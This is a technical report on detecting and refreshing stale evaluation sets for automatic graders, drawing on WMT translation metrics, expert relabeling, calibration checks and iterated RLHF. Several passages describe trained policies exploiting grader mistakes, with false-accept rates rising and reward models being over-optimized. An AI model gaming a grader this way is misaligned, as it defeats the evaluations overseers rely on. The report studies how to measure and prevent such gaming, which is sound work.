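Training doesn't always raise the false-accept rate. With the weak software tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

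In that setting, an audit before training helped predict which tasks would leak rewards. The researchers sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed stricter ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with reward leakage during training. This may be partly because tests run the program, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result. The models were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

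When the error rate does rise, a developer can miss it if the new labels cover the wrong prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained 7B and 8B models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a grader accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points, because the policy had mostly memorized individual answers that the grader accepted. A sample of current outputs on new questions would have missed nearly all of the 34-point gap.

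In math, by contrast, Zhou and Kenton and colleagues found the problem on held-out questions too. Wang's policies had seen at most 1,200 of the 5,473 training problems by step 150, so memorizing answers to repeated questions can't explain their results. Developers who don't know which pattern applies to their task would need labels for both training prompts and new ones.

Current outputs can also hide a grader's false rejections. One strict grader in Yue and Vance's experiments rejected 11 of a policy's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, the policy declined to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. Once a policy stops giving such answers, they remain in the old outputs but almost disappear from a fresh sample, so the grader has almost none to reject and its true-accept rate looks better than it is.

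## Machine translation, a field that relabels its test outputs every year

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic graders with new human judgments every year since 2007. In this field, the policies are translation systems, and researchers call the graders metrics. Most metrics give a translation a numerical score instead of passing or failing it, so researchers usually test a metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings.

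Each year, the organizers collect new source texts, developers run their translation systems on them, and people rate the translations. The metrics task reuses those ratings to rank the metrics. Under the 2026 schedule (WMT, 2026), metric developers got the translations on July 23 and had until August 2 to score them. The conference followed in late October.

The history of BLEU shows why the translations need to be new. This metric, from 2002, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Its formula has hardly changed, yet its correlation with human ratings of English–German translation, in both directions, changed every year from 2006 to 2016 (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU*). The correlation was low for most of the years up to 2012, possibly because strong systems built on hand-written rules tended to get low BLEU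 scores. Those systems later fell behind, and most metrics tracked human ratings of their neural successors well. So a trusted set from 2008 could have made BLEU look worse than it was for the systems of 2019.

### Comparing only the best systems

In 2019, metrics that used a reference generally had correlations above 0.8 with human ratings. But as that year's organizers removed more of the weaker systems from the calculation, the correlations fell in 7 of 18 language pairs. With only the best four systems left, they were near zero or negative. Metrics seemed useful for telling good systems from bad ones but not for comparing the best ones.

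Mathur and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a less dramatic explanation. Among four language pairs whose best systems were close to human quality, the correlation fell in two, stayed the same in one and rose in one. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where the best systems were far from human quality.

Correlations based on four systems are also very unstable. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was close to 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and close to −1 for the top four, although the two groups shared three systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve.

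They found much clearer evidence that very bad systems had inflated the original correlations. Suppose *n* systems include one that is *D* standard deviations worse than the others on both the metric and the human ratings. If the two scores are unrelated among the other systems, the correlation across all of them is

r = D² / (D² + n)

With ten systems and a *D* of 10, that is 100/110, or 0.91, even though the metric can't rank nine of the ten.

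Something similar happened with English–German, where two of the 22 systems were outliers.

| Metric | Correlation, all 22 systems | Correlation without the 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With the outliers included, BLEU looked almost as good as ESIM, a trained neural metric. Without them, the gap was much wider, and YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, could not rank the remaining systems. The two outliers had made the weaker metrics look better than they were, as easy items do for weaker graders in a saturated trusted set.

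Dropping outliers isn't always right, though, because it can hide real errors in the metrics. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored a bad system too highly, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

### When the human ratings are the problem

Mathur and colleagues took the human ratings as correct. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested that assumption by having professional translators rerate translations from WMT 2020. The translations came from 1,418 English passages put into German and 2,000 Chinese passages put into English, with ten translations of each, some by people. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and each translation was rated by three of them, for just over 100,000 ratings in total.

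The professionals used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking translation errors. They read each passage in the context of the whole document, highlighted up to five errors, and gave each a category and a severity. A minor error adds 1 point to the passage's score and a major one adds 5. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyze scores 25, the worst possible score.

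The original raters had given each translation a score from 0 to 100. For Chinese–English, these raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference translation and didn't look at the Chinese. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals score the translations, both using a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows results for four of the Chinese–English translations, with ranks in parentheses.

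| Translation | Original WMT score | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translator | −0.029 (9th of 9) | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 0.102 (1st) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP | 0.028 (8th) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B | 0.060 (5th) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

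The original ratings ranked a professional translator last, behind eight machines. Both groups of professionals ranked the human translations first in both language pairs, whether they marked errors or just gave a score, so expertise probably mattered more than the method for ranking whole systems. The two methods agreed much less on individual passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

The crowd workers also gave everything similar scores. For English–German, their averages ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16 on the same scale. Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced raters can provide a useful signal when translations are poor, but that the signal risks getting lost in noise as quality improves. They didn't rerate older translations, so their data show that the old method was poor at telling translations apart in 2020, but they don't show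 when it stopped working.

The professionals also differed in how strict they were. The strictest Chinese–English rater gave an average MQM score of 6.27 and the most lenient gave 3.50. But each rater judged all ten translations of a document, so a strict rater was strict with every system.

The new labels substantially changed the ranking of the metrics. The metrics' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.88 for English–German and from 0.32 to 0.55 for Chinese–English. Almost all of the metrics agreed with MQM better than the original human ratings did, so WMT had been testing many metrics against labels less reliable than the metrics themselves.

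The professionals' ratings also showed that the metrics, which ranked machine translations fairly well, often failed to recognize translations that were clearly better. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the machine translations being ranked, the average rank correlation between metrics and MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English–German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese–English.

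### Paying for new labels

Professional labeling takes a lot of work, and each language pair needs its own labels. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing their full ranking reasonably well (an expected rank correlation of 0.9) would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. With 20 systems, that is about 19,000 ratings for the first pair and 74,000 for the second.

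WMT has managed to relabel outputs every year partly by sharing the cost. It uses the same ratings to rank both translation systems and metrics, and companies have paid for some of the ratings. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in 2022 Google sponsored MQM ratings by 11 professional translators for two language pairs, and the translation company Unbabel provided ratings by four more translators for a third pair.

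By 2025, the metrics task had grown from 3 language pairs to 16. Raters still used MQM for two of them, but for the other 14 they used a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). In ESA, raters mark errors as major or minor without sorting them into categories, then score the whole translation from 0% to 100%. Each translation in those 14 pairs got two separate ratings (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

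In 2026, WMT switched to contrastive ESA, in which raters judge several translations of the same text at once. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the task covered 21 language pairs, and the test set contained several hundred thousand translations to grade. Shortly before the deadline, WMT dropped English–Korean, which it had covered the year before, because it couldn't get human ratings for the pair.

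The organizers also changed which systems get labels. In 2025, they used automatic metrics to help choose the translations that people would rate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that metric-based rankings may favor systems that use metrics to pick among their own candidate translations. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system but gradually sample the weaker ones less. This would direct more labels to comparisons between the best systems, which are the hardest to settle.

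### Choosing harder source texts

New translations can still be too easy to grade if the source texts are easy. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, who organized the 2025 translation task, subtitled their findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

That year, the organizers used a model that estimates from the source text alone how hard it will be to translate. The 2021 study had already found evidence that this could work, since different translation systems tended to do badly on the same documents. The organizers also chose longer passages and included transcripts of speech.

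They then applied a second filter after the systems had translated the texts. People rated only the half of the texts whose translations differed most between systems. If 20 systems translate a sentence almost identically, paying someone to rate all 20 translations reveals little about which system or metric is better.

Both filters get more information out of each label, but the resulting set no longer represents ordinary translation work. A metric's error rate on it may differ considerably from its error rate on everyday texts. A difficulty model trained on ratings of older systems could also miss texts that are hard for new systems in new ways. Using longer passages also left fewer of them in each language pair.

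### Old metrics on new translations

The 2025 task tested 48 metrics. GPT-4.1, used with a simple prompt, was the best at comparing systems. For the 14 language pairs with reference translations, it put two systems in the same order as the human raters about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. chrF, a 2015 formula that compares short sequences of characters, matched the raters' order 78% of the time.

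These averages include easy comparisons between strong and weak systems. Lavie and colleagues also found that two systems had to differ by 3.0 BLEU points for an 80% chance that human raters would find a statistically significant difference too. But a difference of 0.87 points was usually enough to be significant on a statistical test of the BLEU scores. A developer who relied on that test could be confident about an improvement that people wouldn't notice.

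Some older metrics did very badly. COMETKiwi-22, one of the best reference-free metrics in 2022, ordered only 52% of system pairs correctly. A control that was given the source text but not the translation scored 48%. The new translations may be only part of the reason, since the texts were also longer and harder and many of the languages were new to the task.

In 2025, some systems also translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, which hadn't been a problem before. For example, they wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. The automatic screening before the human evaluation didn't flag these errors. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify translations that a human rater had scored below 10%, using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, and TASER-No-Ref,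 one of the best metrics at ranking systems, only 23%.

To look for errors that the regular translations don't cover, WMT also invites researchers to submit challenge sets, collections of examples built to make metrics fail. The 2025 sets showed that metrics could still give good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

### When references go out of date

In the 2020 data, professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. By 2025, the human reference ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 for English–Russian and between 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese. In five other language pairs, it still ranked first alone.

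Low-ranked references hurt metrics that reward similarity to the reference, because a translation that improves on the reference can lose points for being different. BLEU, chrF and three similar metrics had correlations 0.14 to 0.16 lower in language pairs with low-ranked references than in pairs where the reference ranked first. In the same comparison, six language models that graded without references had correlations 0.14 to 0.20 higher. The language pairs differ in other ways too, but the contrast between the two kinds of metric suggests that reference quality was an important cause.

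A reference can go stale, just as a verdict can, if it is only one of many good answers. The lease expense in Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions is different because it has only one correct answer. In 2026, WMT stopped asking translators to write references from scratch and used edited machine translations and synthetic references instead.

### Scores from different years

WMT's yearly refresh makes it hard to tell whether metrics are improving. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints results from the 2026 task, including scores for several old metrics that were also tested in 2025. The scores below are soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric agrees with human ratings on which of two systems is better and how certain that is.

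| Metric | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.885 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.862 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.724 |

These metrics are fixed formulas or models from 2022, so their scores changed because the test did. The 2025 figures average 14 language pairs and the 2026 figures average eight, and WMT also changed the rating method and the references. chrF's raw score in 2026 was higher than GPT-4.1's 0.849 in 2025, but the best language-model grader in 2026 scored 0.924, ahead of chrF. Running a few unchanged graders every year at least reveals such shifts, and could help link scores across versions of a set.

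Older labels are also hard to combine. *REBEAL* (2026) used WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024 to study errors in human references. The releases had different formats, error categories and numbers of annotations, and some contained errors that the organizers had planted to check whether raters were paying attention. The researchers had to standardize the categories and remove the planted errors before comparing the years.

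### A yearly cycle and a training run

WMT's schedule is far too slow for a training run. In 2026, the conference took place about three months after metric developers received the translations. In one of Wang's experiments, the false-accept rate rose halfway to 100% in about 26 training steps. A developer training a model would need to label much smaller samples much more often.

WMT also compares systems from many developers, most of whom don't train against the same metric. To check whether training on metrics affected the results, Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were very unlikely to have been trained that way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if systems had learned to exploit COMET metrics, which are common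 training targets. But the excluded systems may have differed in other ways, and a training run would have no unaffected systems to use instead.

WMT's main purpose is to rank systems, while training often depends on ranking several answers to the same prompt. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was better than chrF at comparing systems but worse at comparing translations of the same passage, where its accuracy was 0.489 and chrF's was 0.554. WMT used a different measure for individual passages in 2026, and the leading language models beat chrF at both kinds of comparison.

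In 2026, WMT added a task closer to pass-or-fail grading, in which metrics have to identify translations with no errors. The task scores metrics by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit to a grader that accepts every translation, however rare errors become.

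## Detecting a stale set and refreshing it with current outputs

WMT replaces its test outputs every year, whether or not the old ones still work. A developer with a smaller budget will want to check first whether a trusted set has gone stale. The most direct way is to have experts label a small random sample of current outputs, run the grader on that sample, and compare the grader's false-accept rate with its rate on the old set.

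Suppose the grader accepted 12 of the 60 wrong outputs in the old set, or 20%, and accepts 14 of the 35 in the new sample, or 40%. If the true rate hadn't changed, the best estimate of it would be 26 out of 95, or 27.4%. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

z = (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.274 × 0.726 × (1/60 + 1/35)) ≈ 2.1

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3.5% of the time, which is under the usual 5% threshold. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with such small counts, gives 5.5%. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points. The developer has good reason to stop relying on the old 20% rate, but has only a rough idea of the new one.

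The test also misses many real changes. With these sample sizes, a true rise from 20% to 40% would give a significant result only about 56% of the time. The rate would have to reach about 48% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. So a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the old set is still good. Finding 35 wrong outputs takes about 175 labels if the policy is 80% accurate and 700 if it is 95% accurate.

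The false-accept rate can also appear to change because the experts have become stricter or because the company that hosts the grader has updated it. To check the experts, a developer can mix some old outputs, unmarked, into the new batch and see whether the experts give them the same labels as before. To check the grader, *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of anchor items whose human labels are frozen, and has the current grader re-score them at regular intervals. Only a change in the grader can move those scores, so the anchors can't reveal a change in the policy.

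Papers use the term "judge drift" differently. In *Who Drifted*, it means that the grader itself has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses it for a fixed grader whose agreement with people falls because the cases have changed, which is the problem a stale set hides.

### Does a calibration carry over to a new policy?

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a test that gets more out of each label, because correct outputs count toward it too. They first use labeled outputs from one policy to fit a calibration, a formula that converts a grader's score into a prediction of the expert's score. For each new policy, experts label another 50 to 200 outputs, and the developer computes

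residual = expert's score − predicted score

If the average residual is close to zero, the calibration still gives the right average for the new policy. If it isn't, Landesberg and Narayan advise refitting the calibration on the new policy's outputs or reporting no absolute score.

For a pass-or-fail grader, the calibration is two numbers, one for accepted outputs and one for rejected outputs. In this report's first example, 108 of the 124 accepted outputs and 12 of the 76 rejected ones were correct, so the predictions are 0.87 and 0.16. With 100 new labels, the average residual would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

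Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the grader and GPT-5 in place of human experts. They fitted the calibration on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other policies. The calibration passed for the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, where GPT-5's scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o mini also failed the test when it judged its own programs.

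A deliberately bad policy is easy to catch, but it is harder to catch one that has improved in some ways while making errors the grader misses. With the second kind of policy, the test can mislead in either direction.

Suppose the policy in the first example improves from 60% to 69% accuracy while the grader's false-accept rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The grader now accepts 74.5% of the outputs, and the old calibration turns that into a predicted accuracy of 69%. The policy passes because the effects of its higher accuracy and the grader's extra false accepts cancel out, leaving an average residual of zero. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that a zero average can hide errors within subgroups or at extreme scores, and suggest checking the residuals separately for each tenth of the score range. A pass-or-fail grader has only two scores, so a developer who cares about false accepts should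 measure them directly.

If accuracy instead rises to 80% while the grader's error rates stay the same, the policy fails the test by 10 points, because the old calibration has the old policy's accuracy built into it and predicts 70%. Landesberg and Narayan saw this effect when they skewed the share of positive cases in the calibration data from about half to 30% or 70%. Their estimates moved by 14 points, while the epidemiologists' correction formula, which uses only the two error rates, stayed within 1 point of the truth on average.

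Fiedler recommends that the developer use those error rates to estimate Youden's J separately for each policy and put a confidence interval around the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the policies shouldn't share a calibration. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, because the sample may be too small to show a difference.

The gap in J between Gemma's and Qwen's biology answers remained when Fiedler switched to a stronger grader, Gemma 4 31B (0.18 versus 0.53). In a simulation with a difference of 0.3, correcting the scores with a shared calibration produced more bias than leaving them uncorrected.

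Fiedler notes that this check requires some of the labeling that a shared calibration was meant to save. Once the rates prove stable for a grader and a group of models, a developer can keep sharing the calibration. This works if the models are fixed, but in training the policy keeps changing, so an earlier passing result becomes less informative with every step.

### Cheaper warning signs

Some signs of staleness don't require expert labels. They can help a developer decide when to pay for some, but each can be wrong.

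One possible sign of a stale set is the distance between old and current outputs. Developers can compare simple features such as length, or compute how probable the old outputs are under the new policy. But a policy can change a lot without changing how well the grader works. Landesberg and Narayan measured what share of the original policy's answers would be typical of each other policy. The share was 19% for Llama 3.1 405B and 26% for the unhelpful policy. Llama 3.1 405B was therefore further from the original by this measure, yet the calibration worked for it and failed for the unhelpful policy. A grader can also become less accurate when outputs barely change, since a summary with one invented figure may look almost identical to a correct one.

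Disagreement among graders is another sign. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both throughout training. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting mistakes specific to that model.

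This sign misses errors that the graders share. Both of those reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons, so they could have made the same mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, even a unanimous panel of three became more lenient. When graders do disagree, someone still has to find out which is right.

A third sign is that scores cluster at the top of the scale. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that a second, unchanged model used to write a program. In one version of the experiment, part of the reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rated the reasoning against a rubric and gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples. Because the scores were nearly identical, they gave the model being trained little information about which of its attempts were better.

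The resulting policy solved 51.5% of coding problems on average, while a policy rewarded only for passing tests solved 52.3%. When a reward model trained on good and flawed reasoning replaced Qwen as the grader, the average was 54.9%. The reward model differed from Qwen in other ways besides the spread of its scores, so saturation may not explain the whole gain.

*Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports similar bunching in summarization scores. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow were trying to choose a model for the company's products. On three public datasets, a language-model judge gave every model an average of at least 9.97 out of 10 for avoiding invented content. On the company's own contracts, the averages for eight models differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

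Scores like these could mean that the grader no longer notices errors or that the summaries contain almost none, and only labels can show which is true. Fahimi and colleagues caution that nearly equal scores don't imply equal quality.

A wider spread of scores doesn't prove that the grader is good either, because grading errors can cause it. When the team asked for 100-word summaries of several documents together, scores for avoiding invented content spread out and fell by about 5 points on average. The team attributes the drop to the grader treating omitted details as invented.

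### Choosing which outputs to label

To refresh a trusted set, a developer first samples outputs from the current policy. The prompts should reflect how people will use the policy, and during training they should include both training prompts and new ones. Training tends to make a policy's outputs less varied. Bai and colleagues partly compensated for this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

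The next step is to choose which outputs the experts will label. A random sample is simple, but it contains few wrong outputs when the policy is accurate. Another grader can flag outputs that look suspicious so the experts see more of them.

Suppose the current policy has produced 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong. The second grader flags 1,000 outputs, including 300 of the wrong ones. The developer has the budget to label 1,000 outputs and randomly picks 600 from the flagged outputs and 400 from the rest. The grader under test accepts 30% of the wrong outputs that the second grader flags and 80% of the wrong outputs it doesn't flag, because the two graders tend to miss the same errors.

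| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 200 |
| Labels | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs found, on average | 180 | 8.9 |
| Weight of each labeled output | 1.67 | 22.5 |
| Wrong outputs that the main grader accepts | 30% | 80% |

The experts find about 189 wrong outputs, compared with 50 from 1,000 random labels. But the sample no longer represents the policy's errors, so the developer has to weight each labeled output by the number of outputs it stands for. For a flagged output that is 1,000/600, or 1.67. For an unflagged one it is 9,000/400, or 22.5. Then

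false-accept rate = total weight of the wrong outputs accepted / total weight of all wrong outputs

Of the 500 wrong outputs, the main grader accepts 90 flagged and 160 unflagged ones, so its true false-accept rate is 50%. The weighted estimate is also 50% on average. Without the weights, the grader appears to accept 61 of 189, or 32%. Labeling only flagged outputs would give an estimate of 30%, which weighting could not correct because the sample would include none of the errors that the second grader misses.

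The 189 wrong outputs don't make the estimate more precise than the 50 would, because about nine of them account for about 96% of its variance. Those nine come from the unflagged group, where they represent 200 wrong outputs. Changing the main grader's verdict on one of them would move the estimated rate by 4.5 points, compared with a third of a point for a flagged output.

| How the 1,000 labels are spent | Wrong outputs found | Standard error of the false-accept rate |
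|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 6.7 points |
| 600 flagged, 400 unflagged | 189 | 6.7 points |
| 300 flagged, 700 unflagged | 106 | 5.5 points |

Moving half of the flagged labels to the unflagged group finds fewer errors but gives a better estimate, about as good as one from 1,400 random labels. The best split depends on how good the flags are, which a developer can learn from a small first batch.

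The 600-label version is still useful for other purposes. It would measure the main grader's false-accept rate on flagged errors to within about 4 points, compared with about 16 points for a random sample. It would also give the developer many more examples to read and compare graders on. But if two graders differ mainly on errors that nobody flagged, the comparison will depend on the same nine outputs.

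Landesberg and Narayan's method uses the same principle. If a developer deliberately labels more of the uncertain cases, their formula has to include each output's probability of being chosen. The developer needs to record those probabilities when choosing the outputs, because they're hard to reconstruct later.

### Items that fool one grader

A refreshed set is biased against the current grader if the developer fills it with outputs that grader got wrong, on the grounds that a new grader should fix those errors. Suppose the current grader, A, and a new grader, B, each accept 250 of the same 500 wrong outputs, and 150 of these are accepted by both. If the developer keeps only the 250 that A accepted, A's false-accept rate on the set is 100% and B's is 60%, although both have a rate of 50% on the full 500. A set built from B's mistakes would make A look better by the same amount.

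Weights can't correct this either, because the wrong outputs that A rejected had no chance of being included. Collecting the mistakes of several graders reduces the bias against any one of them but still leaves out the errors they all catch, so it overstates every grader's false-accept rate. A developer can keep these items as a separate test of known weaknesses and use a random or weighted sample to compare graders.

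Netflix keeps a similar distinction for the graders that check its recommendation explanations, short messages about why a member might like a title. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) started with about 900 human-labeled explanations, including failures written by experts, synthetic borderline cases and samples from the real system. About 54% were failures, far more than the system normally produces, because the team needed enough bad examples to measure and improve the graders. They state that results on this set describe agreement on a balanced and deliberately difficult benchmark, not how many bad explanations reach members.

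### Labeling, merging and retiring

The experts should label the outputs without seeing the grader's verdict or knowing which outputs the second grader flagged. An expert who knows that the grader accepted an output may check it less carefully, which would make the labels agree with the grader more than they should. The experts should also see flagged and unflagged outputs in random order, so that they don't learn to expect mistakes in one batch and correct work in the next.

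At Netflix, every "fail" label comes with a written reason. A reason such as "cites a scene that isn't in the film" can show that the policy has started making a new kind of error even when the overall failure rate hasn't changed. Kong and colleagues also use the reasons to find cases where a grader rejects a bad explanation on the wrong grounds. A second language model compares the grader's reason with the human's, and its verdicts matched those of trained raters on 98.6% of a 300-pair sample.

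When merging the new labels into the set, the developer should record the policy version, date, rubric and sampling weight for every item. Estimates for the current policy should use only current outputs. For example, pooling the two samples from the staleness test would give a false-accept rate of 27%, which is wrong for the old policy and probably for the new one too. The larger sample would also make that figure look more precise.

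Old items that every serious grader gets right can move out of the main set and serve as regression tests and anchors. But retiring easy items lowers every grader's score, and replacing them with harder ones may also change what the set measures. *Make Benchmarks Live Again* makes this argument about benchmarks for policies and describes a system of AI agents that rebuilds saturated math and coding benchmarks with new problems while keeping the original subjects and skills. The new versions separated weak, medium and strong models more clearly. A trusted set can likewise keep its mix of tasks fixed unless the policy's real work has changed.

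After a refresh, graders' scores on the new set can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Since graders are programs, the simplest solution is to run the old grader on the new items, but the company that hosts its model may have withdrawn it. Exam boards face a similar problem when different students take different versions of a test, so they include some of the same questions in both.

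Suppose grader A scored 94% on version 1 and is no longer available, while grader B scores 88% on version 2. On the 50 items that both versions share, A got 45 right and B got 47. B's lower overall score is therefore more likely to come from harder new items than from worse grading. But the two-item difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that B is better.

Shared items are also stale, because they come from an older policy. They link the versions only for the kinds of error that policy made, so they won't reveal whether B is worse than A at catching new kinds.

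### How often to refresh

How often to check and refresh the set depends mainly on how fast the outputs change. If they change as fast as they did in Wang's training run, even a weekly refresh could come too late. A product that keeps the same model for six months may need only occasional checks, unless its users start asking for different things.

Each week during Netflix's tests, human raters label about 300 new explanations, chosen partly by the grader's verdict and favoring newer titles, and the team adds them to the benchmark. At that rate, five weeks of new labels would outnumber the original 900. If agreement between a grader and the raters falls below a threshold, the system starts revising the grader's rubric, and a person reviews the result.

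This never happened during the five-week test that Kong and colleagues report. The graders may have stayed accurate. But a week's sample with a 10% failure rate would contain only 30 failures, too few to reveal most moderate changes.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A developer who runs a test at the 5% level every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. *Who Drifted* uses "anytime-valid" tests, which limit the overall chance of a false alarm no matter how often the developer checks. A developer using ordinary tests can guard against false alarms by labeling a second, larger sample after an alarm.

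A full refresh can wait until a check fails. *PromptOps* studies when to recalibrate a grader by revising its instructions and reports substantial trade-offs that depend on cost and on the model behind the grader. A schedule that works for one grader may therefore not suit another.

### Repeated collection in training

Developers who train reward models on human comparisons began collecting fresh comparisons years ago, and their results are the best available evidence on how to combine old and new labels. But these labels are mostly used for training, so not all of the lessons apply to a trusted set.

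In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they blamed on a lack of examples of very good responses. A policy trained to get high scores could supply those examples, so roughly every week they trained the best policy they could and had crowd workers compare its responses. They then mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and retrained both the reward model and the policy.

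They had three collections of comparisons. The first came mostly from their early models, the second from models that generated several responses and used a reward model to pick the best, and the third from the policies trained in the weekly cycle. Their final reward model, trained on data from all three, agreed with people's preferences on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first collection, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

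A test set of only the early models' responses would therefore have overstated the reward model's accuracy on the latest responses by 7 points. Bai and colleagues took the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. Crowd workers may also have labeled less consistently when both responses were good, which would lower measured accuracy even if the reward model were no worse.

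To check whether the new data helped, they trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the first collection and another, using identical settings, with the same number split evenly among all three. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. However, each policy's training prompts came from the same collections as its comparisons, so the newer prompts may have contributed to the improvement as well as the newer responses.

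*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 for a similar warning that training shifts a policy's outputs away from those its reward model learned from, which makes a fixed reward model inaccurate.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what to do with old comparisons as new ones are collected. They ran four rounds, and in each they collected new comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a reward model and then trained a policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policies had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained in each round had 70 or 160 million.

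In each round, the reward model was trained on one of three datasets: only the latest comparisons, all the comparisons so far, or a mixed sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data. Training on any of the three worked much better than stopping after one round. After a single round, the large model's score for the policy fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive with all three datasets.

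Using all the comparisons worked best, and the mixed sample was slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as the others, and reward models are harder to exploit when they train on more data. The mixed sample is the fairer test of whether old comparisons are worth keeping, because it was the same size as the set of latest comparisons. Its advantage was small, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the extra data.

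Gains flattened after about three rounds, and every method the team tried still left some over-optimization after four. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from a version that had learned to exploit a reward model often failed to recover, even after the reward model had trained on new comparisons. So it's better to catch a rising false-accept rate early than to rely on the next refresh to fix the problem.

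These experiments used small models and simulated labels, but their results agree with Singh and colleagues' finding that graders trained on newer answers judge those answers better. The evidence favors adding new labels and keeping the old ones when training a grader. A developer still needs to analyze current outputs separately to measure the grader, because old outputs can improve training without being representative of what the grader now has to judge.

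### Attempts to avoid new human labels

Repeated labeling is slow, so researchers have tried to produce labels for current outputs automatically. Lang and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each prompt from a policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group had at least half of the answers, they treated an answer from that group as better than one from outside it. They added these synthetic comparisons to the human ones and retrained the reward model, then the policy.

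The new policy's responses beat those of a fixed reference model 50.2% of the time according to simulated judges, up from 46.8% with ordinary training. With human data and human judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. Lang and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

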